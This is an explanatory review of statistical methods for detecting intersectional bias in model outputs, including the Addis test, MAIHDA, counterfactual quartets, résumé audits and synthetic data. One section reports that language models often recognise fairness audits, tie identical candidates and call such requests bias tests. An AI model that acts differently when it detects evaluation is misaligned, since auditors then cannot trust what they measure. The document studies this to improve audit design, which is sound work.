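The problem is harder with more attributes and more than one outcome. Rahul and colleagues study audits in which a language model answers many questions about each fictional person. They found that such audits usually call a combination intersectional if it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. To apply this rule to several outcomes at once, they treat the average answers for a group as a point in space and measure its distance from the average for everyone:

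excess = (distance of the combination) − (larger of the distances of its two attributes).

The rule flags any combination whose excess is positive.

Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, and the two effects add. A Muslim woman is then rated 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, so her distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This is more than 4, the larger of the two separate effects, so the rule flags her even though the effects don't interact.

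Rahul and colleagues prove exactly when this happens. Let u and v be the shifts that the two attributes cause, with u at least as long as v. If the effects are additive, the combination shifts by u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2(u · v),

where u · v is the dot product, which is positive when the shifts point in broadly similar directions. The excess is positive when the right-hand side is, meaning when u · v > −|v|²/2. For shifts of equal length, this covers every angle below 120 degrees.

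With a single outcome, such as loan approvals, the shifts can only be in the same direction or in opposite directions. The rule then flags every additive combination whose effects are in the same direction, including the Black women in Table A, and none whose effects are in opposite directions.

The rule can also miss real interactions. Suppose being a woman raises the anxiety rating by 3 and being Muslim lowers it by 4, so the additive prediction for a Muslim woman is −1. An interaction of −1.5 moves her to −2.5, which is still closer to the average than Muslims in general, so the rule does not flag her. With several outcomes, the direction of the interaction also matters. In the first example, an interaction of 1.5 increases the distance from 5 to 6.5 if it is in the same direction as the combined shift, but only to 5.2 if it is at a right angle to it.

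Audits often add a significance test, but usually one for whether identity has any effect at all. Rahul and colleagues represent these tests with a "shuffle null", in which they repeatedly shuffle the identities among the fictional people, leave the answers in place, and recalculate the excess. Shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion as well as the interaction. Those separate effects, if real, can therefore push the excess above its shuffled values even when there is no interaction.

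### The additive-residual test

Rahul and colleagues' alternative, Addis, measures how far a combination is from its additive prediction. It has five steps:

1. Fit a linear regression for each outcome, with a separate coefficient for every value of every attribute and no product terms. The regression splits each person's answers into a predicted part and a residual, the part it cannot explain.
2. For each combination of two values, average the residuals of the people who have both. The length of this average is the additive residual distance.
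3. Generate artificial datasets with no interaction. Keep everyone's predicted part, flip the signs of each person's residuals together or leave them all as they are, at random, and add the two parts back together. Then repeat the first two steps on each dataset.
4. Subtract from each combination's observed distance its average across these datasets, and divide by its standard deviation. This makes small and large subgroups comparable.
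5. Record the largest standardized distance in each artificial dataset. Flag a combination only if its own exceeds 95% of these maximums.

The third step is called a Freedman–Lane null. If two attributes interact, the residuals of people who have both tend to have the same sign. After the random flips, about half are positive and half negative, so they cancel out. The attributes' separate effects remain because they are in the predicted part. The last step keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit at about 5%, however many combinations the auditor tests.

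In Table B, the actual rates differ from the additive prediction by 0.05 in every subgroup, a quarter of the interaction contrast. With 10,000 people, the sign flips would produce a distance above 0.01 only about 5% of the time, so the test would easily detect the interaction. In Table A the distance is zero.

All four subgroups in Table B have the same distance, so the test cannot show that Black women are the ones the lender treats differently, and the auditor has to look at the rates. In larger tables, one strong interaction also produces residuals for other combinations that share one of its attributes. Rahul and colleagues check for this by adding the strongest combination to the regression and retesting the others.

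The sign flips assume that different people's residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Approve-or-reject decisions break the second assumption unless approval rates are near one half. If a lender approves 90% of a group, most residuals are +0.1 and a few are −0.9. Rahul and colleagues found that Addis tolerated some violations of these assumptions, but they tested it on questionnaire answers, not yes-or-no decisions.

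### A benchmark built from real answers

To find out which tests work, Rahul and colleagues needed data that resembled real answers but contained only interactions they had planted. They started with language models' answers to 82 questions about 10,000 fictional people. For each person, they added the overall average answer to the average shift for each of the person's six attribute values. They then took the difference between the real answer and this sum, gave it a random sign, and added it back. This keeps the separate effect of every attribute and removes the interactions.

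They then planted interactions by shifting the answers of everyone with a chosen combination. They measured the shift in standard deviations of the unexplained part of the answers. Every test had to examine 738 combinations, each with at least 50 people. It could use either the separate questions or nine trait scores calculated from them, such as anxiety and extraversion.

The main comparison uses 150 datasets, 50 from each of three models. The table gives the results for trait scores. Recall is the share of planted interactions that a test finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

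| Measure | Null | Datasets with a false alarm | False alarms per dataset | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Shuffle | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 0.06 |
| Excess | Freedman–Lane | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| Additive residual distance (Addis) | Freedman–Lane | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 0.99 |

The false-alarm columns come from datasets with no planted interactions, and the last two columns come from datasets with planted interactions of one standard deviation. The usual rule, in the top row, flagged 66 of the 738 combinations on average when none interacted. Replacing the shuffle null nearly eliminated these false alarms, but the rule still missed two thirds of the planted interactions.

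The paper also uses larger sets of 500 datasets, each set from a single model, and its figures differ slightly between the larger and smaller sets. In one larger set with no interaction, the excess on trait scores was still positive for 75.5% of combinations. Across 22 of these larger sets, drawn from five models, Addis had a false-alarm rate of 2.6% to 7.0%. This range is a better guide than the 8.7% in the table, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.7% to 24.4%.

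The gap in recall between 32% and 84% probably flatters Addis. For this comparison, Rahul and colleagues planted a pattern that Addis itself had found in real answers. They acknowledge that this is not a fair contest. A separate experiment, with the Freedman–Lane null for both measures, explains the gap better:

| Size of planted interaction | Direction | Recall, excess | Recall, Addis |
|---|---|---|---|
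| 0.4 | Along the combined shift | 43% | 38% |
| 0.4 | At a right angle | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Along the combined shift | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 | At a right angle | 35% | 97% |

The excess is slightly better than Addis when the interaction exaggerates the additive effects, and much worse when the interaction moves the answers in a new direction. With nine trait scores, most directions are nearly at right angles to the additive effects, so Addis has the advantage unless interactions tend to follow those effects. In a loan audit where approval is the only outcome, the interaction can't be at a right angle to the additive effects, so most of this advantage disappears.

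No test was good at finding small interactions. At 0.2 standard deviations, Addis found 4% of the same pattern on trait scores. For comparison, the extra 20-point penalty in Table B is about 0.4 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no decision with a rate near one half has a standard deviation of 0.5. That penalty is easy to detect with four subgroups of 2,500 people. Detection is much harder in an audit of 738 combinations, because many are small and the significance threshold for each must be adjusted for the number of tests.

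### Rounded answers

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding a model's underlying score to a whole number can create an interaction. Suppose the score for a reference person is 2.2, being a woman adds 0.2, and being Muslim adds 0.2. The reference person's 2.2 rounds to 2, as does the 2.4 of someone with only one of these attributes, but a Muslim woman's 2.6 rounds to 3. The two attributes therefore interact in the answers even though their effects on the underlying score are additive.

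When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers in 150 datasets with no planted interaction, between 660 and 724 of the 738 combinations departed from additivity, most by a tiny amount. They therefore did not count a flag as false if it fell on a combination where rounding alone had created an interaction that Addis should be able to detect, about three per dataset. By this count, Addis raised a false alarm in 20% of the datasets. The figure is 40% if every flag counts as false, as in the literal wording of the plan they published before the experiment.

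A control experiment suggests that Addis itself works properly. Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, and Addis raised false alarms in 3.0% to 6.5% of datasets. The extra flags therefore come from interactions that exist in the rounded answers, and they are errors only if the auditor cares about the scores behind those answers. Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming any single flag with a model designed for ordered categories.

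The problem should be worse for approve-or-reject decisions, which round a score to two values. The strict lender described earlier scores everyone additively, but its approvals have an interaction contrast of 0.081. With 10,000 applicants, that is more than four standard errors, so any good test of the approvals would detect it.

The next table compares Addis with methods other researchers use. MAIHDA comes from health research. PERMANOVA tests a pair of attributes, such as gender and religion, as a whole and cannot identify which combination of their values is responsible.

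| Test | False alarms, unrounded (trait scores / questions) | Recall / precision, interaction in one question | False alarms, rounded | Recall / precision, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 8.7% / 4.7% | 53.1% / 0.98 | 20.0% | 78.1% / 0.72 |
| Per-item regression, robust errors | 9.3% / 3.3% | 97.1% / 0.53 | 99.3% | 58.8% / 0.20 |
| Per-item regression, classical errors | 36.0% / 100% | 99.2% / 0.15 | 100% | 85.9% / 0.20 |
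| MAIHDA | not run | not run | 96.7% | 76.0% / 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | not run | not run | 73.3% | 72.7% / 0.02 |

The planted interactions are one standard deviation in size in the unrounded data and two in the rounded data. MAIHDA and PERMANOVA are slow, so Rahul and colleagues ran them on only 30 datasets. PERMANOVA's 73.3% is 22 out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 88%.

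The scoring also favours Addis here. A flag on an interaction created by rounding counts as a false positive unless Addis would be expected to detect that interaction. A more sensitive test can therefore lose precision by detecting smaller interactions that are just as real in the rounded answers. The other methods' low precision is still a practical problem for an auditor who wants a short list of combinations to investigate.

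The old rule does surprisingly well on rounded answers when paired with the Freedman–Lane null. It raised false alarms in only 5.3% of datasets. It found 69.2% of planted interactions of two standard deviations with a precision of 0.98, while Addis found 78.1% with a precision of 0.72. At one standard deviation, the old rule found only 5.2% of planted interactions, while Addis found 29.5%.

Rounding also affects a simpler test called HInter, which flags hidden bias when changing two identity words together changes the model's answer but changing either word alone does not. The Muslim woman whose score rounds up to 3 meets this condition. In simulated additive data, HInter flagged nearly every question.

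### When per-item regression does better

Per-item regression fits a separate regression to each question, with a product term for the combination, and tightens the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. With classical standard errors, which assume that answers vary equally in every subgroup, it produced a false alarm in every unrounded dataset when it tested separate questions. With robust standard errors, which allow the variation to differ, its false-alarm rate was about the same as for Addis.

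Regression is much better than Addis at finding an interaction that affects only one question. With robust errors, it found 97% of these planted interactions, while Addis found 53%. Addis combines all 82 questions into one distance, so a change in only one is easy to miss. Regression is less precise, though. About half of its flags were wrong, probably because a strong interaction also leaves residuals in related combinations, which a more sensitive test detects.

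When an audit covers only one outcome, there are no outcomes to combine, so Addis and a regression with robust standard errors test almost the same quantity. The choice between them should matter less than whether the auditor uses an additive baseline and adjusts for the number of combinations tested.

### MAIHDA and small subgroups

MAIHDA stands for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, describe it as an additive regression with one extra term for each subgroup:

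outcome = additive prediction + subgroup's departure + individual noise.

MAIHDA assumes that the departures, which represent the interactions, follow a bell curve centred on zero. In one example, five attributes make 384 subgroups. A regression with every product term would need 384 coefficients, but MAIHDA needs only 13, plus one variance for the departures and another for individual noise.

Because the model expects most departures to be near zero, it shrinks each observed departure by multiplying it by

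variance of departures ÷ (variance of departures + individual variance ÷ number of people in the subgroup).

Suppose subgroups' departures from the additive prediction have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and approval rates are near one half. If a subgroup's observed approval rate is 10 points below the prediction, the model estimates a departure of 9.6 points for a subgroup of 2,500 people, but only 3.3 points for a subgroup of 50. This shrinkage keeps the auditor from reading too much into a few unusual cases, but it also hides real interactions in small subgroups, which are often the ones an intersectional audit is meant to protect.

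Unlike the metrics in Kanubala and Valera's experiment, MAIHDA also gives the share of the variation between subgroups that additive effects explain. Calculated directly from the rates, this share is 100% for Table A, 67% for Table B and 0% for Table C. In practice, a reliable estimate needs many more than four subgroups.

Some researchers hoped that shrinkage would also solve the problem of testing many combinations at once. In a simulation study, *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, Bell and colleagues found fewer false positives with MAIHDA than with a regression that included every product term, according to *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024). But they also warned that the method relies on assumptions that are likely to be wrong. A bell curve, for instance, poorly describes a lender that penalizes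 one subgroup and treats the others additively. Evans and colleagues say that shrinkage only partly overcomes the problem. Rahul and colleagues' 96.7% is not enough to decide the question, because they ran MAIHDA only on rounded answers, where almost every combination departs slightly from additivity.

An auditor may care more about estimating each subgroup's rate accurately than about detecting an interaction. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) compared seven methods for estimating these rates. The study simulated 192 subgroups, planted two-way and three-way interactions between attributes, and set the outcome's average rate at 3% or 15%. It generated each scenario 1,000 times at each of four sample sizes, from 2,000 to 200,000 people.

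With 50,000 people or more, nearly every method that allowed for interactions was more accurate than an additive regression. With 2,000 or 5,000, MAIHDA was the best of the seven, but no better than the additive regression, which had no terms for the planted interactions. A sample of 2,000 leaves about ten people per subgroup, and at a rate of 3%, most subgroups would have no cases. The regression with every product term often failed to produce an answer, succeeding in only 16.7% of samples of 2,000 at the 15% rate with categorical attributes.

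## Probing finished models with invented people

An auditor who probes a finished model can only choose which people to ask about and how their attributes relate to each other. The auditor cannot plant a bias in the model and usually cannot see how it learned one. Rahul and colleagues used two designs, factorial and quartet, and with the quartets they found an interaction that they had missed with the factorial design.

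### Factorial designs and counterfactual quartets

In a factorial design, the researcher assigns each attribute independently of the others. Suppose a researcher invents 10,000 loan applicants this way, assigning each a race, gender and income, with equal numbers of each race and gender. About 2,500 of them are Black women, whose incomes are on average the same as everyone else's. The income-only lender from the first section had a contrast of −0.1 because more of the Black women who applied were poor. With the invented applicants, its contrast would be zero, apart from chance. The researcher can also use the lender's decisions on these applicants to test every other pair of attributes, such as race and income.

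Independence is also a correlation structure, with every correlation equal to zero. No real population looks like that, so the researcher gives up realism to separate the effects.

A counterfactual quartet consists of four descriptions of one invented person, identical except for two labels, which appear in all four combinations. Suppose a model scores the same résumé 70 for a white man, 68 for a Black man, 72 for a white woman and 66 for a Black woman. The contrast for this résumé is 66 − 68 − 72 + 70 = −4, and the researcher averages it over many résumés. Since nothing else in the description differs, the −4 must come from the two labels or from randomness in the model's answers.

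Quartets also give a more precise estimate of the contrast. With n different people in each subgroup, its standard error is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Much of that variation comes from the rest of the résumé, such as experience and education. A quartet holds these fixed, so they cancel out of the contrast if they add the same amount to all four scores. If they also account for 90% of the variance, the standard error falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, for the same number of requests.

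The drawback is that each set of quartets tests only the two labels the researcher picked. A factorial design can search hundreds of combinations, so it makes sense to start with one and then use quartets to check its findings and any combinations it was too small to test.

### The IndiPersona audit

Rahul and colleagues call their 10,000 fictional Indian people IndiPersona. Each person has a caste, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, age and socioeconomic status. A prompt describes the person in a short scene, such as at a ferry landing, with one sentence for each attribute. The model then has to rate a statement like "This person is the life of the party" with a single number. The 82 statements come from five questionnaires on personality, need for cognition, empathic concern, anxiety and depression. Thirteen open models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each rated every person on every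 statement, giving 820,000 answers per model.

Rahul and colleagues applied their additive-residual test to the nine trait scores and flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups per open model, or 3.0%. The usual "worse than each part" rule, paired with the shuffle null, flagged 52, or 7.1%. Only about nine subgroups per model were on both lists, so the usual rule missed more than half of the interactions that the additive test found. The additive test flagged 7.5% when they applied it to the separate questions instead of the trait scores.

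Gender identity and sexual orientation were the strongest pairing on trait scores in all 14 models. Their 12 combinations made up less than 2% of those tested but received a third of the flags. All 13 open models showed an interaction for transgender people described as queer and for those described as heterosexual, and 12 showed one for queer men. These three findings overlap. When Rahul and colleagues added the queer transgender combination to the regression, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models.

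No combination involving caste was significant in more than four of the 13 models, but the design was weak there. With 31 caste labels and six levels of socioeconomic status, there are 186 combinations and an average of only 54 people in each. Rahul and colleagues therefore tested one caste combination with quartets, alongside three other pairs of labels:

| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Open models in which it exceeds the yardstick |
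|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | (yardstick) |

The last row is included for comparison because nobody expected two such small changes to interact much. The interaction of caste and class was more than four times as large and nearly matched the one for queer transgender people. Models typically rated a poor working-class Dalit as more conscientious and less extraverted than you would expect from adding the separate effects of the two labels. An auditor who relied on the factorial design alone could have wrongly reported that the effect of caste simply adds to the effects of all the other attributes.

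The interactions are small on any one trait. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than the additive prediction. The overall distance is large because the model's answers shift slightly on many questions. These are ratings of personality and symptoms, so they do not show whether the same models would treat anyone worse in a decision about a job or a loan.

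The direction of an interaction also depends on the prompt's wording. Rahul and colleagues tested two rewordings of every prompt on 12 of the models. With the original wording, seven of the 12 rated queer transgender people as less anxious than the additive prediction, but only five did with one rewording and one with the other. The interaction between gender identity and orientation was more consistent. At least two of its four key combinations remained significant in ten models with one rewording and in eight with the other. An auditor who used a single wording could therefore report fairly safely that these two attributes interact, but not whether the combination raises or lowers the anxiety rating.

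Individual flags are less reliable. In a fresh sample of 5,000 people, tested on five models, only 52% of the flagged combinations were significant again. The smaller sample probably explains part of the drop. Rounding may also have caused some of the original flags, because the models answered in whole numbers.

### Résumé experiments that cross race and gender

Résumé experiments test models on a task closer to a real decision. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers randomized race and gender independently of qualifications across about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The leading models favoured women and gave Black men lower scores despite identical qualifications.

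For one of OpenAI's GPT models, the researchers also worked out what would happen if an employer hired everyone with a score of at least 80 out of 100, which was about 35% of applicants. Compared with similar white men, the chance of being hired was 1.4 percentage points lower for Black men, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.7 points higher for Black women. The interaction contrast is

1.7 − (−1.4) − 1.4 + 0 = 1.7 points.

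Being Black lowered men's hiring rate by 1.4 points and raised women's by 0.3, so an auditor who ignored gender would see an average race gap of about half a point. If the résumés were split equally among the four subgroups, the standard error of the contrast would be about 0.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the contrast is in hiring decisions, and the cut-off at 80 could have created some of it, as cut-offs did in earlier examples.

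Results on race differ between experiments. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered application materials to suggest an applicant's race and gender, and found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect that the cause is training meant to correct bias. In the same study, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, the adverse impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates, was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Changing only the names and pronouns in the same materials allowed a more precise comparison, as quartets do.

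Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In each domain, they paired each of 12 profiles with 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. They sent five models 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, for example, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092.

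The 36 comparisons are between groups, such as Black and white applicants, and do not test whether race and gender interact. The names fully cross race and gender, so they would allow such a test, but with less precision. The interval above implies a standard error of about 0.023, and an interaction contrast would have roughly twice that. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction, the interaction would have to be about 0.13 points, nearly three times the race difference. The result is good evidence against large racial gaps in these models' ratings, but weaker evidence against an interaction.

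### When the model recognizes the test

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models often recognise an audit when the applications are identical. The models tied all four candidates every time a ranking contained one profile under four names, and every time the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When given an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These ties don't show how the models would rank real applicants, partly because the instructions allowed ties and the candidates had the same qualifications.

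To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran put four profiles of different quality in each ranking and rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. Only 2% of the answers to the open question then mentioned fairness or bias. This design separates race from quality only when the researcher averages over many rankings. A researcher using quartets should also disguise the test, by sending the four versions in separate requests.

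A subset of a balanced dataset can easily be unbalanced. In one check, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring cases, and the ratings of Black applicants appeared to fall by 0.32 points. But in that subset, Black names happened to be on weaker applications, with an average rating of 2.96 before the rewording, compared with 3.39 for the other group. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference was −0.01. Race and quality were independent in the full design but correlated in the subset, so a researcher needs to check the balance again before analysing any part of a factorial dataset.

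The order in which candidates were listed affected their rank at least as much as their race did. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

### Writing and scoring résumés with different models

Writing thousands of résumés by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly use language models. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing software that ranks job applicants. A language model first writes résumés with no name, age or other personal details, some suited to the job and some not. It is then instructed to add personal details to each résumé without changing the qualifications. The unsuited résumés test whether the software wrongly promotes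 unqualified people from a favoured group.

Yashwant and colleagues advise that if a language model scores the résumés, it should come from a different family than the model that wrote them, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style. Suppose the writing model phrases the women's versions slightly more in its own style than the men's. A scorer from the same family might then rate the women higher, and the auditor would mistake the effect of style for gender bias. This advice is a precaution rather than an experimental finding, since they scored their example with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar those lists are.

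The writing model may change the qualifications by accident, and using a different scorer doesn't solve this problem. To check for such changes, Yashwant and colleagues compare each version's similarity to the job description with that of the original résumé. But they also use the difference between these two scores to measure bias. If adding a disability lowers the score, this check cannot show whether the software penalizes disability or the writing model weakened the résumé. A better check would compare the lists of skills and jobs directly, without using the software under test.

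In their example, they ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs, under a baseline description and nine variants. Of 90 results, 86 passed their thresholds and four were borderline. However, each variant changes two to four personal characteristics at once. The variant that moved candidates' ranks the most describes an older woman with a disability, whereas the baseline is a young man without one. Any of these three changes, or an interaction between them, could be responsible.

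The nine variants are enough to work out nine separate effects if the auditor assumes that the effects add together. This uses all the data, so none is left to test that assumption. To test for an interaction between age and disability, the auditor would need all four combinations of the two, with everything else fixed.

### People outside the range of real data

Assigning attributes independently produces some improbable people and others who make no sense. IndiPersona includes men described as lesbian and children with a stated sexual orientation. Given the equal quotas, about 27% of its people fall into one or both categories.

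A model's predictions for such people may be a poor guide to its behaviour with real ones. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, make this argument about a common way of measuring how much a model relies on a feature. The analyst shuffles that feature's values among the people in the data and records how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling breaks the feature's correlations with the others, so a model that uses both pregnancy and gender has to make predictions for pregnant men. There were none in its training data, so these predictions depend on how its algorithm extrapolates.

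Hooker and Mentch showed the effect with simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, and the first five had equal weights. When the features were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked those five as equally important. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. Linear models still gave the correct ranking, because a straight line continues in the same direction outside the data.

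The same problem can produce a false interaction. Suppose a lender's records contain no retired students. The approval rate is 0.6 for people who are neither retired nor students, 0.5 for retired people and 0.5 for students. A linear model without a product term predicts 0.4 for a retired student, which gives a contrast of zero. A decision tree that splits on retirement first has no retired students to separate from other retired people, so it predicts 0.5, and the contrast is 0.1. The two models agree about everyone in the records, but an auditor who probes them with all four combinations would find an interaction in the tree and none in the linear model.

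Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose shuffling features while keeping their correlations. One of their methods converts every feature to a normal variable, predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the part it could not predict, and converts the result back. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the originals if the features fit a Gaussian copula, the standard recipe described earlier. That condition can fail in an intersectional audit. For example, a feature that equals 1 for Black men and white women doesn't fit a Gaussian copula when race and gender are balanced, so the method could break the link the auditor is looking for.

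Restricted shuffling also measures only what a feature adds to the information in the others. To measure an interaction, the auditor needs all four combinations, including any that are rare in real data. Rahul and colleagues kept the contradictory people for this reason, but warn that a flag on such a combination may only reflect the contradiction. None of their three main findings directly involves a contradictory combination.

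Contradictory people can still distort the results for others. With three genders and four orientations in equal numbers, an interaction of size d in one combination leaves a residual of −d/6 in each other combination with the same gender. A strong interaction for "lesbian men" could therefore look like a weaker, opposite one for queer men. The quartets for queer transgender people avoid this because none of their four versions is a lesbian man.

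Auditors should probably distinguish rare people from impossible ones. A rich Dalit may be improbable, but a model could still be applied to one, and an intersectional audit is partly meant to protect such people. If the model behaves erratically because its training data included few of them, they bear the consequences. A contradiction like a pregnant man in a hospital's records is more likely to be a data error, and an auditor can leave it out without losing much. Rare combinations should stay in the audit, with their results reported separately.

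### Independent or realistic attributes

Researchers can also give invented people the same correlations as a real population, instead of making their attributes independent. This shows what each subgroup would experience, including any harm that comes from lower income, but no longer shows whether the model responds to the group labels themselves. It also brings back the problem of small subgroups. If 1% of people have one attribute and 2% have another, and the two are unrelated, a realistic sample of 10,000 contains about two people with both. The researcher would need about 250,000 invented people to get 50.

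A controlled comparison can start from realistic people. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, generated more than 14,000 CVs to represent the Mexican labour market in six occupational categories, then switched only the perceived gender. Education and experience can be correlated as they are in Mexico, while each comparison between a man and a woman still uses two versions of the same CV. Because only gender changes, the experiment cannot detect an interaction between sensitive attributes, but adding a second label would be enough to extend it to quartets of CVs.

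The choice of base people still affects the result when the interaction depends on a further attribute. Suppose a model gives Black women an extra 20-point penalty, but only if they are poor. The average contrast then depends on how many of the invented people are poor:

| Incomes of the invented people | Share who are poor | Average contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned independently, half of them poor | 50% | −0.10 |
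| Like those of all applicants in a town | 10% | −0.02 |
| Like those of the Black women who apply there | 30% | −0.06 |

All three averages are correct, but each describes a different set of people. The researcher can calculate any of them from the contrast among the poor, −0.2, and the contrast among everyone else, zero. Independent assignment is the most efficient way to measure these two contrasts because it puts enough people in both groups. The researcher can then weight the contrasts by the real shares, if reliable population figures exist.

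## Synthetic stand-ins for small real groups

Researchers designed the invented people in the last section to isolate a model's response to group labels. An auditor may instead want to know how a model treats the Black women who actually apply for loans, but the test data may include only 20 of them. The auditor could train a generator on all the real records, use it to produce 10,000 synthetic records of Black women, and run the model on those.

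### How a generator enlarges a small subgroup

The idea comes from *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) by van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues. They fit a generator to the test records, then use it to produce records for one subgroup at a time. Their generator, CTGAN, trains one neural network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) compares CTGAN with simpler generators. A Gaussian copula generator follows the standard recipe from earlier, but estimates the distributions and correlations from real records. A tree-based generator fills in a record one column at a time. SMOTE creates a new record by interpolating between similar real ones.

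The gain from these methods comes from the other applicants' data, because none of the methods adds information about Black women. A generator can learn from thousands of people how income relates to savings and apply that to the 20 Black women, whose own records are too few to establish the relationship. This works only if the relationship is the same for Black women.

The auditor runs the lender's actual model, so a rule in the model that penalizes Black women will show up even if the generator is mediocre. But to estimate a subgroup's selection rate, the generator must reproduce how the features the model uses are distributed in that subgroup. To estimate an error rate, it must also generate the correct outcomes for people with those features.

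The income-only lender from the first section approves 60% of Black women and 70% of everyone else, because half of the Black women are poor, compared with a quarter of the other applicants. Suppose the generator learns from the three large subgroups that neither race nor gender affects poverty, and its data include too few Black women for it to learn otherwise. A quarter of its artificial Black women will be poor, and the lender will approve 70% of them. With 10,000 artificial Black women, the usual standard error is less than half a percentage point, so the estimate looks very precise even though it is 10 points too high.

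An approval rate estimated from the 20 real women would be right on average, but its standard error would be 11 points. With fewer than 24 women, even this generator gets closer to the true rate than the real data typically would. But the generator's interaction contrast is always zero, while the true one is −0.1. A stand-in can therefore improve the estimate of a subgroup's rate and still be useless for finding an interaction.

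### Agreement with large real test sets

Van Breugel and colleagues tested their method on five medical and financial datasets. They estimated model performance from a small real test set and from synthetic records, then compared both estimates with performance on a large held-out set of real records. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the average error across three types of model was 11.90 with synthetic records and 20.29 with the small real test set, apparently in percentage points of accuracy. The improvement is large, but an error of 12 points is still bigger than many of the gaps an auditor looks for.

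They also fit several generators with different random starting points, and use the spread of the results as a margin of error. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real data and contained the true value more often. But generators of the same design can share a mistake. If all ten wrongly make a quarter of the Black women poor, they will produce similar but wrong approval rates. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real records, and also when there are many.

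Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found such a crossover in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They adapted an image generator to produce chest scans from a prompt giving age, sex and whether the patient has COVID-19. They then tested a COVID-19 classifier on three sets of scans: a large real set as the reference, a small real set like one a hospital might have, and a synthetic set as big as the large one. They scored the classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

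| Scans of the subgroup in the small real set | Error of synthetic estimate | Error of small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

The small set has about 90 slices (cross-sections of the chest) per patient, so 1,500 slices come from only about 17 people. The synthetic scans also produced the same ranking of seven age and sex subgroups as the benchmark, while the ranking from the small real set only partly matched it (a rank correlation of 0.61).

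However, the comparison favours the generator. Ibrahim and colleagues trained it on 62,829 slices, then pooled those slices with 24,969 others and split the pool into the large and small real sets. About 70% of the large set, which served as the benchmark, should therefore be images the generator was trained on. A hospital with only the small set would have far less training data. The study also used only one dataset and one generator, whose control of age was weak. A separate classifier identified the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic scans, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five groups.

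Ibrahim and colleagues suggest taking each subgroup's performance figure from whichever source, real or synthetic, has the lower error at that subgroup's size. This is reasonable for estimating one subgroup's performance but risky for comparing subgroups. On sets of equal size and composition, the classifier scored 0.949 on synthetic scans and 0.984 on real ones. An auditor who used synthetic scans for a small subgroup and real scans for a large one could therefore find a gap of 0.035 due entirely to the change of source.

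### Joining two datasets that share a column

Sometimes the auditor has data on many people but no record of their race or gender. *Beyond Internal Data* proposes to supply the missing attributes from another dataset. For example, a bank might know its applicants' occupation and savings, while a census lists occupation, race and gender. To build a complete record, the auditor draws an applicant from the bank's file, then draws a race and gender from the census figures for that applicant's occupation.

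The paper calls the problem "ill-posed" because many joint distributions fit both files, and it adds an assumption to pick one. The simplest versions assume that, among people with the same occupation, race and gender are independent of savings and of the loan outcome. A third version instead sorts people into unobserved classes, but it also has no data linking race to savings.

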